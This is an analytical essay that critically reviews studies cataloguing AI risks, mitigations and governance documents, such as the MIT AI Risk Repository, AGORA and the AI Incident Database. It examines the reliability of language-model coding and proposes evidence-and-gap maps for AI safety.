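*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the repository with two other sources. The first is a collection of model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Model cards are short documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. The second is the AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed. In January 2025 it contained 869 incidents, based on 4,406 media reports.

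In July 2024 Hugging Face had 461,181 model cards. A keyword search for terms such as "limitations", "bias" and "misuse" found 64,116 cards with a section on risks, but in 52,983 of these the developer had left the template's request for information in place. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of all the model cards, named any risks. Together they contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copied from other cards.

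Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract the mentions and sort them into the repository's seven domains. They ran the classification three times and kept a category if it came up at least twice. GPT-4o sorted the incidents in the same way. For the repository, they used the labels its team had assigned by hand.

They report that the repository contained 967 risks from 43 frameworks, although the version with 43 frameworks had only 777.

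| Domain | Developers' mentions | Repository entries | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about the two domains missing from the table. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of their mentions and 27% of recorded incidents, while failures and limitations of AI systems made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Developers wrote little about the other domains, which account for about half of the incidents.

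Misuse makes up a fairly similar share of the repository and the incident data, but the types of misuse differ. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents, compared with 5% of entries in the current repository. Disinformation and surveillance make up another 7% of incidents, leaving almost no misuse incidents that involve cyberattacks or weapons, a subdomain that 60% of the repository's documents mention. Under privacy and security, leaks of personal information and attacks on AI systems each make up about 6% of the repository, but leaks account for 7% of incidents and attacks for 1%.

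### How reliable the comparison is

Rao and colleagues tested their classifier by running it on the repository, where it assigned the same domain as the repository's team 83% of the time. This is also the closest thing to an outside check on the repository's coding, although it relied on a language model and covered only the seven domains.

Many of the disagreements involved entries that fit more than one domain. One entry warns that AI-generated content "can lead to the spread of false information, discrimination and bias, privacy leakage". The repository's coders filed it under discrimination and toxicity, while GPT-4o classified it as misinformation, and both domains fit.

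But the disagreements were not evenly spread. GPT-4o assigned 32 entries to misuse that the human coders had put elsewhere, and another 26 to misinformation. Rao and colleagues find that experts mention these same two domains too little. The 32 misuse entries are about 3% of the repository. If GPT-4o favoured misuse to the same extent when classifying incidents, the change of coder could account for up to three of the five percentage points between incidents and the repository on misuse. The true effect is probably smaller, because GPT-4o must also have moved some entries out of misuse. Rao and colleagues could have avoided the problem by using GPT-4o's labels for all three sources, since the test had already produced them for the repository. The gap on socioeconomic and environmental harms, 18% against 4%, is much too wide for the change of coder to explain.

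Copying may also distort the developers' figures, because a developer who adapts an existing model may keep its model card. Rao and colleagues counted repeated mentions, arguing that risks also recur in the repository and harms in the incident data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because several authors who each warn of biased hiring software have made separate judgements. Rao and colleagues report nearly the same percentages for their catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks, so either copying made little difference or both sets of figures come from the same count.

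They also treat the repository as a record of researchers' views, although it includes reports by governments, IBM and the insurer Allianz. It would be more accurate to attribute the views to people who write general frameworks.

### Do experts overlook fraud?

Rao and colleagues conclude that both researchers and developers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. These harms depend on what people decide to do with a model, which is hard for researchers to foresee and even harder for the developer of a single model. Their example is a video model whose card lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". Criminals have used deepfake videos, which imitate real people, to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. A developer would learn little from that description of the risk about how to prevent such fraud.

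The case that developers discuss misuse too little is fairly strong. Misuse made up only 4% of their mentions of risks in 2024, and that was four times its share in a 2022 sample of model cards. But model cards are supposed to describe particular models, and someone who publishes a small program for labelling photographs has little reason to discuss fraud.

Researchers did not overlook fraud, though they may have underestimated how soon it would become common. In the current repository, 73% of documents mention some form of misuse, 37% mention fraud, scams or manipulation specifically, and one entry in twenty is about fraud.

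Timing probably explains part of the difference. A timeline from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies incidents in the Incident Database using the same taxonomy, shows the share involving fraud, scams and manipulation rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Many of the frameworks date from 2023 or earlier, when there were fewer such incidents.

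### Or do the news reports miss slower harms?

The other explanation is that the incident data are incomplete. The Incident Database depends on news coverage, and its editors combine several reports of one event into a single entry. A deepfake scam is easy to record this way because it has a victim, a date and a sum of money. Higher electricity demand from data centres or a gradual fall in wages is harder to record because it lacks these details, and a reporter may not be able to say which AI system was responsible.

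The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* contains at most three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. That is probably fewer than the 4% found by Rao and colleagues, which would be about 35 incidents in all, so the two classifiers seem to apply different criteria. A separate analysis of severity in the tracker found only one incident in the whole database with more than negligible direct damage to the environment. Incident counts are a poor measure of AI's environmental effect, because training and running large models uses electricity and water every day but seldom produces an event that a newspaper would report as an AI failure.

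News coverage also affects trends in recorded incidents. TIME magazine reported that AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. It attributed part of the rise to greater media attention. Some of the growth in recorded fraud may have the same cause, since deepfakes of well-known people are newsworthy.

Even a well-reported incident can be hard to record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by people with seven years' experience of incident reporting, describes uncertainty as unavoidable. Editors often can't establish the cause of an incident, the extent of the harm or the technical details of the system. Using a language model to classify incidents adds further judgements. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) presented one such tool, the first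 to sort the whole database by the MIT taxonomies, as a proof of concept.

Rao and colleagues accept that news reports miss slow harms, and they use this to defend researchers' interest in inequality, power and the environment as "forward-looking". They therefore fault researchers for mentioning a harm less often than the news does, but attribute the difference to gaps in news coverage when researchers mention it more often. Both judgements may be correct, but the percentages can't establish either.

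There is also little reason for a good list of risks to resemble the mix of recorded harms, as both explanations assume it should. A list needs one clear entry on deepfake scams, however many people lose money to them. It should also include disasters that have not happened yet and so have no recorded incidents. Incident counts also don't reflect severity. A warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers counts as one incident, and so does an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll.

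The repository and the incident data are also becoming less independent. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, two of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 came from studies of incidents. Li and colleagues based their framework on 499 incidents involving generative AI, and it has entries in all seven domains. Stanley and Lettie, writing for the American research organisation MITRE, based theirs on 135 chatbot incidents, and it has no entries under misuse. Even when a framework is based on real harms, the risks it covers depend heavily on which systems its authors chose to study.

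Records from outside the news would do more to settle the question. Banks and police forces record fraud that no newspaper reports, and electricity companies measure how much electricity data centres use. If AI-assisted scams were as common in bank records as they are in the news, there would be a much stronger case that experts had underestimated them.

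## Maps of mitigations and of governance documents

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks from AI. The initiative behind it has since made two maps of proposed responses to them. One collects the safeguards that published frameworks recommend, and the other sorts laws, bills and standards by the risks they discuss. Both teams tried to save labour by using language models. The first team found so many errors that it checked every entry against the documents by hand. The second team used a model to code about a thousand documents and later questioned one of its own main findings.

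### Building the mitigation map

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) define a mitigation as an action that makes a risk less likely or less harmful. They copied 831 mitigations from 13 documents dating from 2023 to 2025. The documents include the first International AI Safety Report, a British government paper on emerging safety practices, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's Senate Bill 1047, which never became law.

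The team began with documents it already knew, followed their references, looked up prominent authors and organisations, and screened the results informally. This unsystematic search is a reasonable way to find well-known frameworks, but it can't show how common a recommendation is in the whole literature. Most of the 13 documents address companies that build or deploy the most advanced general-purpose models. They are much less useful to a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, or to the regulator that oversees it.

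The initiative had adapted an existing framework for the repository, but this time it did not start from any single framework. The researchers extracted the mitigations in four documents, grouped similar ones, and tried arranging the groups in several ways, such as by stage of risk management, by who carries out the action, or by the risk it addresses. They could place the most items by combining two arrangements, one by stage in an AI system's life and the other by whether a mitigation acts on the technology or on people and organisations. They then revised the scheme three times, testing each revision on a new document.

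The result has four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 35.5% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 29.8% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 20.6% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12.2% | Model safety engineering (38) |
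| Unclassified | 16 | 1.9% | |

The 16 leftover items include "avoiding hype", testifying to policymakers and maintaining a safety-first culture. Several describe an organisation's character more than its actions, so they have no obvious place in a taxonomy of actions.

### What the counts reflect

The subcategories "testing and auditing" and "risk management" together account for 30% of the mitigations. Several others have about ten entries or fewer each.

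| Subcategory | Mitigations | Share | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15.3% | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 15.0% | 13 |
| Environmental impact management | 11 | 1.3% | 5 |
| Whistleblower protection | 10 | 1.2% | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1.1% | 5 |
| Conflict-of-interest protections | 8 | 1.0% | 3 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 1.0% | 5 |

These shares come from the published counts. Saeri and colleagues write that each of the last five subcategories makes up less than 1% of the total, but by their own counts only two do. The six subcategories under transparency add up to 173, while the table's total for the category is 171. Both these discrepancies and the differences among the small subcategories are trivial.

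NIST's generative AI profile contributed 203 mitigations and the British paper contributed 170, together 45% of all entries, whereas Senate Bill 1047 contributed ten. As with the repository, the number of documents that recommend a mitigation is therefore a better guide to what framework authors leave out than its share of entries. For example, whistleblower protection and conflict-of-interest protections have almost the same number of entries, but seven documents recommend the first and only three recommend the second.

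The two largest subcategories, risk management and testing and auditing, are large partly because they are vague. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier account of the project, gives examples of what the team had to file under risk management, such as judging whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, applying a hazard-analysis technique from systems engineering, and updating the checks an organisation makes before it buys generative AI. Testing and auditing covers outside audits, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The team is considering splitting both subcategories, after which neither may still rank at the top, even though the recommendations being classified would be the same.

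The counts are even less informative about what works. The map records which safeguards documents recommend, but not their cost, their effectiveness or how they affect one another. The initiative highlights the shortage of entries on model alignment, which means getting AI systems to follow human goals and values, because it considers alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophe. The shortage is real in these documents, but a framework can recommend an alignment method in a single line. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, could count as one entry, and so could a background check on key staff, so the counts would not help someone decide where to spend a safety budget.

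### Why many mitigations have no matching risk

A company worried about a particular risk mostly can't use the mitigation database to find safeguards against it. Saeri and colleagues call matching mitigations to risks a critical next step.

Part of the difficulty is that only seven of the 13 source documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks. One, for example, pairs a system for validating alignment with the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals. Two more imply a link through their wording, as when the British paper recommends evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. The other four contain no links.

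But the seven documents that explicitly link mitigations to risks supplied 539 of the 831 mitigations, or 65%. The researchers recorded an identifier, a name and a description for each mitigation, with no separate field for the risk. For many entries, the missing information is therefore probably in the original document, and copying it out would be tedious but not very difficult.

Other mitigations have no matching risk because they don't act on any one risk. A board committee on safety, a confidential reporting line and a plan for responding to incidents could help with almost any risk. Assigning each of them to all 24 of the repository's subdomains would be accurate but useless, and choosing one subdomain would be arbitrary. Any future count of mitigations per risk will have to treat these general measures separately, or a risk that only they address may appear to have no safeguards.

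### What organisations did after real incidents

The mitigation map records advice, whereas Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, started from what organisations did after something had gone wrong. They gathered 9,705 news articles from three collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database. They then used GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to list the responses described in each article. About 6,900 articles described at least one.

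The model next proposed categories for the responses, working through them in batches, and the researchers compared its proposals with the MIT taxonomy by hand. They kept all 23 subcategories and added nine. Two of the new ones, on investigating incidents and on training and support, fitted into existing categories. The other seven formed four new categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a product or disabling a feature
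- legal and regulatory enforcement, including lawsuits and fines
- financial and market measures, such as compensation
- avoidance and denial, in which a company rejects responsibility

GPT-5-mini then labelled the responses in each article with up to five subcategories, assigning 23,994 labels in all. Of these, 9,629 (40%) went to the new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion, dividing the 9,629 labels by the 14,365 that went to existing subcategories. The number of subcategories grew by 39%.

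The incident data fill a real gap, because frameworks written for developers barely cover courts and compensation, which matter a great deal once someone has been harmed. The training subcategory would also fit one of the 16 items that Saeri and colleagues could not classify, a programme to teach staff about AI. But the gap is smaller than 40% suggests. The MIT taxonomy already lists emergency shutdowns and rollbacks as examples of incident response, and its access management category includes limits on who may use a system. Many of the labels for corrective and restrictive actions could have gone in those two categories.

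Denial is a stranger addition. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that it serves to limit a company's liability and does not directly reduce the harm, so it isn't a mitigation by the definition that Saeri and colleagues used. It makes sense in a taxonomy of how companies respond to incidents rather than in a taxonomy of mitigations.

The extraction has a similar problem. GPT-5-mini produced nine entries from one article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. One entry was an action, YouTube's removal of more than 50 channels, but another was only the company's statement to a journalist that it acts quickly when it finds inappropriate content.

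The study also does not answer the question in its title. It shows which responses newspapers reported, and reporters rarely return a year later to find out whether a response prevented further harm. The three collections also overlap in the events they cover, and the method description mentions no step for removing duplicates, so a widely reported scandal may be counted several times. The two taxonomies are best used together as a checklist, but neither provides evidence for preferring one safeguard to another.

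### A map of governance documents

The second MIT map uses AGORA, a living collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts on AI, run from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues presented it in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* as a response to the rapid spread of AI laws and standards and the lack of shared concepts for describing them. AGORA has its own tags for harms and governance strategies, but the MIT team wanted to code the same documents to the repository's 24 subdomains, so that people could compare the risks in frameworks with those in legislation.

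In October 2025, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) announced a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, measuring their agreement and the cost of each approach. The team chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the April 2026 update covers over 1,000 documents, and lists additional classifications such as legislative status and AI lifecycle stage.

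The pilot used a five-point scale for coverage. According to a summary of the update by the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team replaced it with a three-point scale that it considered more reliable, and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. For the 24 risks, the points are:

1. **No coverage:** the document does not mention the risk.
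2. **Minimal coverage:** the document mentions the risk in a few sentences at most and describes no specific measures against it.
3. **Good coverage:** the document sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

The two rounds gave similar rankings.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most covered | Governance failure; security weaknesses and attacks; lack of transparency | Security weaknesses and attacks; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness; loss of privacy; lack of transparency |
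| Least covered | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; devaluation of human work | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; devaluation of human work; concentration of power; environmental harm |

The team changed the scale, the instructions and the set of documents between the two rounds, so the differences are not evidence that lawmakers' interests changed.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact figures for part of the archive. It uses the model's labels for 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

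| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 (39%) | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Devaluation of human work | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 |
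| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Most mentions are brief. In no subdomain do even half of the documents that mention the risk give it good coverage.

### The "governance failure" error

Governance failure is the risk that rules and oversight will be too weak or too slow to keep up with AI. It came first in the pilot's list, which may suggest that lawmakers are very concerned that their laws are inadequate.

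More likely, the model misclassified text about governance as text about governance failure. A bill that creates an oversight board often uses words such as "oversight", "compliance" and "risk management", but it may not discuss how oversight could fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's undated page *AI Governance Map* acknowledges that the model's understanding of this subdomain is "not correct enough" to support the subdomain's place among the most covered risks.

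The team tried to fix the problem. Under the scoring instructions quoted by Hung and colleagues, a document describing governance structures doesn't count unless it explicitly describes how they might fail or become ineffective. Yet governance failure has far more documents with good coverage than any other subdomain in their data. They single it out as the only widely mentioned risk that the documents often treat in depth, but it seems much more likely that the error persisted.

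The scale may make the mistake more likely. To earn the top score, a document must describe measures against a risk in some detail. This works well for fraud, because a document with detailed measures against fraud is clearly about fraud. But nearly every law describes governance measures in detail, so a model that misreads the subdomain has plenty of text to support a high score.

On its current page about the map's risk findings, the MIT AI Risk Initiative again lists governance failure among the most covered risks, but without the specific warning. It does warn that the model tends to overestimate coverage in documents that contain governance-related language, and that the scores indicate only broad patterns. A reader who sees only the ranking could easily miss that this tendency may have raised governance failure's position.

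The figures for competitive dynamics may have the same bias. Many federal documents urge the United States to stay ahead of China, and a model could mistake this for a warning that a race will lead developers to neglect safety. Nobody has published a check of this, but the figures offer some support for it. Supposedly, 37% of the federal documents mention the risk, compared with 21% of the frameworks in the repository, but only one in six of those federal documents covers it well.

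Hung and colleagues' appendix also swaps two definitions. It prints the definition of cyberattacks and weapons under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and the definition of fraud under "cyberattacks", probably because the initiative's website and journal article number these two subdomains in opposite orders. If the error is only in the appendix, the results are unaffected. If the model was given the swapped definitions, the counts of 160 documents for fraud and 112 for cyberattacks are unreliable. So is the finding that only a fifth of the documents on fraud mention the financial sector, which would be less surprising if many of them were really about weapons.

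### What the archive contains

The map's results describe the documents in AGORA, which are mostly American. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a paper on building a question-answering system from the archive, reports that the US Congress is the authority behind more than half of them. Most of the documents had their latest activity in the past three years.

Many of the documents in the archive have no legal force. According to the newsletter's summary of the April update, most are classed as binding law, but only 44% of those are in effect, while 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. A member of Congress can introduce a bill about almost anything, so the archive is better evidence of what American legislators have proposed than of what companies must do.

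The documents also vary widely in importance. A section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a research fellowship and names AI as a possible priority counts the same as an executive order on AI policy. Hung and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with AGORA's exclusion of general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. This exclusion matters for risks such as fraud. Cloning a customer's voice to empty a bank account breaks laws that are much older than the technology, and those laws would not appear in the map.

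A different selection of documents and a stricter scale can produce very different results. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored a small set of policies and company commitments by whether they contain enforceable provisions. Only 2% of its cells received the top score, nearly all of them for two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Such laws have little effect on totals dominated by documents from Congress.

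### When a language model can code a map

In 2025 the mitigation team used several language models to extract mitigations from documents. The models missed some mitigations, merged others, and occasionally added ones that were not in the documents. They were more useful for suggesting which subcategory a mitigation belonged to.

The difference has much to do with how easily a person can catch a mistake. A reviewer can check a suggested category by reading a name and a short description, but checking an extraction means reading the whole document, because the output doesn't show what is missing. That takes up most of the time saved. Saeri and colleagues still compared the extractions with the original documents, and had a person accept or change every suggested label. Even so, a tired reviewer may still accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have made themselves.

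Coding a whole law against 24 risks combines both tasks. A reviewer can check a label of good coverage fairly easily by finding the relevant paragraph, but has to read the whole law to check that a label of no coverage isn't the result of an overlooked sentence. The stronger models of 2026 probably overlook less, but this has to be tested on the task itself.

Six documents are too few for such a test. In the federal data, the average document covers about four of the 24 subdomains, so 84% of scores are "no coverage". A coder who always gave that score would agree with the map on 84% of judgements. The rare subdomains are even harder to test. If multi-agent risks appear in 9 of 684 documents, a random sample of six has about an 8% chance of including at least one of them. The pilot could help the team choose between models, but it could not establish how well the chosen model recognises the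 lowest-ranked risks.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of models on a related task. Two people and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The models that fell short of the human standard on the 24 subdomains missed it by about one incident. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The team then used a model to analyze the errors and propose clearer instructions. With these instructions, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human standard on every classification.

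This is encouraging, particularly because the weakness was specific and better instructions corrected it. But the standard was lenient. The team compared how often each model matched the reviewers' final answers with how often the two reviewers had agreed before discussing their answers. Suppose the reviewers initially agreed on seven incidents out of ten and resolved each of the other three by adopting one person's answer. Each reviewer would then match the final answers on 8.5 incidents on average, so a model that matched seven would meet the standard but do worse than the reviewers. The team also developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, and it plans to hold back others for a proper test.

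Popchanovska and colleagues checked more items, 300 randomly chosen texts, and found that rewording the instructions changed each category's share by only 1 to 3%. They published no error rate, however, and stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can misapply a category in the same way every time. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reviews evidence that errors by language models can be systematic, and that good results on a test set don't guarantee reliable labels on a new or larger collection. If a model consistently misapplied "governance", labelling more documents would not correct the error, whereas random errors would partly cancel out over a thousand documents.

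Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organisations that set standards for evidence reviews, issued a joint statement on AI in 2025. They accept the use of AI if reviewers can show that it does not compromise the rigour of their work. Reviewers remain responsible for the result, a person must oversee the process, and the published report must disclose any use of AI to make or suggest a judgement.

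The mitigation map meets these conditions reasonably well, at least for its use of AI. The team disclosed which models it had used and how they failed, and people made the final decisions. The AGORA map meets the condition on disclosure, but its results have been published faster than evidence of their reliability. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on the project's main page that it relies on spot checks and that a systematic validation study is still under way. Meanwhile, Hung and colleagues have based a further analysis on the labels, though they recommend more extensive validation.

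Because it would be expensive for people to code all thousand documents, they could check only the subdomains where a few mistakes would matter most. The federal data contain only 46 mentions of multi-agent risks, devaluation of human work and concentration of power combined. AGORA documents average about 1,800 words, so the documents behind those mentions would be about as long as one book. Finding the mentions that the model missed would take longer, but a keyword search followed by a random sample of the remaining documents would give a fair estimate of their number. For governance failure, two people could read fifty of the 107 documents with supposedly good coverage and count how many discuss it at all.

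## Evidence and gap maps: the AI and equity map and a proposal for AI safety

The MIT mitigation map lists recommended safeguards but doesn't show whether anyone has tested them. An evidence and gap map, which arranges research in a grid of interventions by outcomes, would provide part of that information. The Campbell Collaboration and the EPPI Centre have published a large map of research on AI and equity. In 2025 a contributor to an online forum suggested making such maps for AI safety, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published one.

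### How a Campbell map works

White and colleagues illustrate the format with a map of homelessness programmes. One row heading, health and social care, covers health services, addiction support and end-of-life care. The column headings include health, housing stability and public attitudes. Suppose researchers offered addiction treatment to people living on the street and recorded whether they had a home a year later. Their study would go in the cell where addiction support meets housing stability. If they had also recorded participants' health, the study would also appear in a second cell.

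White and colleagues advise map teams to take their headings from a widely accepted international classification if one exists. The team that mapped disability programmes took both its rows and columns from a World Health Organization scheme. If none exists, a team can draw on the strategy papers of the main agencies in the field, project documents, or earlier research. The homelessness team started with the categories of an earlier review and revised them heavily after consulting experts.

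Most maps include both original studies and systematic reviews, and the protocol sets out which study designs qualify. Teams also search public registries for unfinished studies, which helps funders avoid paying for a trial that someone else is already running. Reviews are harder to place on the map than original studies, because a coder can go by the question the reviewers asked or by the studies they found, and the two may not match. For example, a worldwide review of school programmes covers poor countries in principle but may contain no studies from them. White and colleagues lean towards coding by the studies found, because people using a map of poor countries are annoyed to open a review that contains no studies from those countries.

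Readers can filter the grid by features such as study design, region or population, for example to see only randomised trials in Asia. If the team has rated the quality of the studies or reviews, it can show the ratings as colours. Saran and White report that 3ie colours systematic reviews green, orange or red, for high, medium or low confidence in their findings.

A reader can click on a title in a cell's list of studies to open its database record. A good record describes the intervention, setting, study design and main findings, and links to the study. White and colleagues generally advise against coding whether an intervention worked, so ten trials of an ineffective programme look the same on the grid as ten trials of an effective one.

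### The AI and equity map

The AI and equity project began from a concern that organisations often use AI to make decisions without much transparency, even though it may worsen existing inequities. According to the EPPI Centre's *AI and equity* page, the team searched 19 databases and found 34,541 records, of which 8,485 were duplicates. OpenAI's GPT-4 screened the other 26,056 and kept 6,628, about a quarter. It then sorted these into categories the team had defined in advance.

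The categories cover the area in which people use AI, such as health, and the type of equity issue, rather than interventions and outcomes. White and colleagues allow this, and these headings suit a reader who wants to know whether anyone has studied, say, AI and disability in schools. But "mitigating bias" is a single category, so the grid doesn't show which ways of reducing bias researchers have tested, or whether they measured any effect on people.

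Most of the records are in two areas. In an early count of 5,914 records, 3,395 (57%) were studies of general bias and inequality in computer science, and 1,582 (27%) were studies of the same topic in health. This concentration made the rest of the grid look almost uniform, so the team published a second version that leaves out computer science, the category for mitigating bias, and records coded only as "bias" without further detail. Smaller topics are easier to see in this version, but a cell that is empty in it may contain studies in the full map, so anyone looking for gaps needs to check both.

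The team found large gaps for many marginalised groups. It also found fewer than 50 systematic or scoping reviews, less than 1% of the records, and most were about gender or race. A policymaker interested in other forms of inequity would probably have had to read the original studies. The shortage may be partly because a large share of the records come from computer science, where systematic reviews are less common than in health. The count comes from the original search, so it misses any reviews published since 2023.

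In November 2024 the team repeated its searches and found another 10,380 records, nearly a third as many as in the first search. According to the EPPI Centre's *Artificial intelligence and equity* (2024), a newer model, GPT-4o, then screened and coded everything again, and people checked samples of its work. Of 175 records they checked in the new map, 13 (7%) did not belong there and five had no abstract. The model coded 141 of the remaining 157 without mistakes. In four cases it made a serious error that could leave the record without an equity code and so hard to find on the grid.

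These results are good, and someone looking for studies of race and health care would hardly notice the errors, but they matter more in cells with few studies. At the same error rates, a map of 6,628 records would include about 490 that don't belong and about 160 that are hard to find. Unusual populations are probably harder for a model to match to a category, so some of those 160 may belong in the cells that look emptiest.

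The team also reports that the model missed no relevant records among 221 that people checked. If a quarter of these were relevant, as in the first search, the true miss rate could still be around 5%.

### The proposal for AI safety

The forum post illustrated its proposal with a mock-up of a map about speeding up or slowing down AI progress. The 13 rows are policies, ranging from taxes and subsidies to sanctions, military intervention and treaties. The three columns are data, algorithms and compute (computing power), the main inputs to AI development. A letter in each of the 39 cells rates the strength of evidence as low, medium or high. The post's author acknowledged inventing all the letters, so they support no conclusions about the policies.

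The mock-up's design would be a problem even with real data. Every cell has a rating and none lists any studies, so the mock-up cannot show a gap. Rating a cell properly would require a systematic review, and the full grid would need 39 of them. The post explains the ratings in terms of GRADE, a standard scheme for judging the certainty of a body of evidence, which reviewers normally apply after combining the studies. A Campbell map takes much less work because coders only have to decide which cell a study belongs in.

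The columns also list outcomes that are only indirectly related to safety. A treaty might reduce the supply of computing power without making AI safer, so a study of its effect on computing power would not show whether it improved safety.

One reader who knew such maps from other fields replied that they are useful when a field is settled enough to agree on outcomes, but was unsure what the outcomes would be for AI safety. The reader thought a map could still help people find out whether anyone had tried something yet.

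### Does a map need agreed outcomes?

A map needs less agreement than the objection, taken literally, would require. A systematic reviewer can only combine comparable outcomes, but a mapper can give each outcome its own column. Someone who cares about housing and someone who cares about health can use the same homelessness map. Similarly, people who disagree about whether discrimination or human extinction is more urgent could share a map of AI safeguards.

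A more serious problem is that safety researchers rarely measure what happens to people. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of papers accepted at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, 93.8% relied on automated metrics. Only 1.1% (about 24 papers) used data from participants, 0.8% (about 17) used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% (about 9) used audits. Silva defined safety narrowly and did not search medical or education journals, so a broader map would contain more studies of these three kinds.

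In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues identified 52 papers with strong causal evidence about AI in education, up from 20 in March. These were only about 3% of the 1,686 papers in the repository they drew on. They sorted the 52 by outcome, with 16 on science and technology and 11 on social and emotional outcomes. Still, their work shows that researchers can fill a map's column on user outcomes by running trials.

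For AI safety in general, three outcomes are obvious candidates for columns: attack success rate, incidents and harm to users.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that make a model break its rules. It is easy to measure, and its column would fill quickly, since 422 of the papers in Silva's sample are mainly about red teaming. But the rate depends on which attacks the researchers try. A filter that blocks nearly every attack on a published list may do much worse once people learn how it works. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found none that tested a safeguard after users had had time to adapt to it. Some of the children in those studies had already worked out how to get around moderation.

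Incidents are closer to what people care about, but it is hard to connect them to safeguards. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children by type of harm and failure, but did not code which safeguards were in place. To treat incidents as an outcome, researchers would need to compare rates before and after a company introduced a safeguard, or between similar products with and without it. That requires knowing how many people used each product. Reports also capture only a small part of the harm. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* estimates that people used AI to make fake sexual images or videos of at least 1.2 million children in eleven countries within a year.

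Harm to users is the most direct of the three outcomes, but it takes the longest to study. Some experiments would also be unethical, such as exposing children to extremist material. The column would stay empty for the catastrophes that worry many safety researchers most, because nobody can run a trial that has a catastrophe as one of its results. Researchers could only use proxies for these, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

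### What proxies leave out

Jiao and colleagues describe three cases that a map based only on attack success rates would miss. In one, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a commercial app in 2023 to make nude images of their classmates. The app worked as designed, so there was no attack to measure, and the girls in the images had never used the app.

In another case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that such conversations can be dangerous even if no single message crosses a safety threshold, so testing individual outputs could miss the danger. In the third case, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The model's error was ordinary, but no person had to confirm the detection before armed police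 responded.

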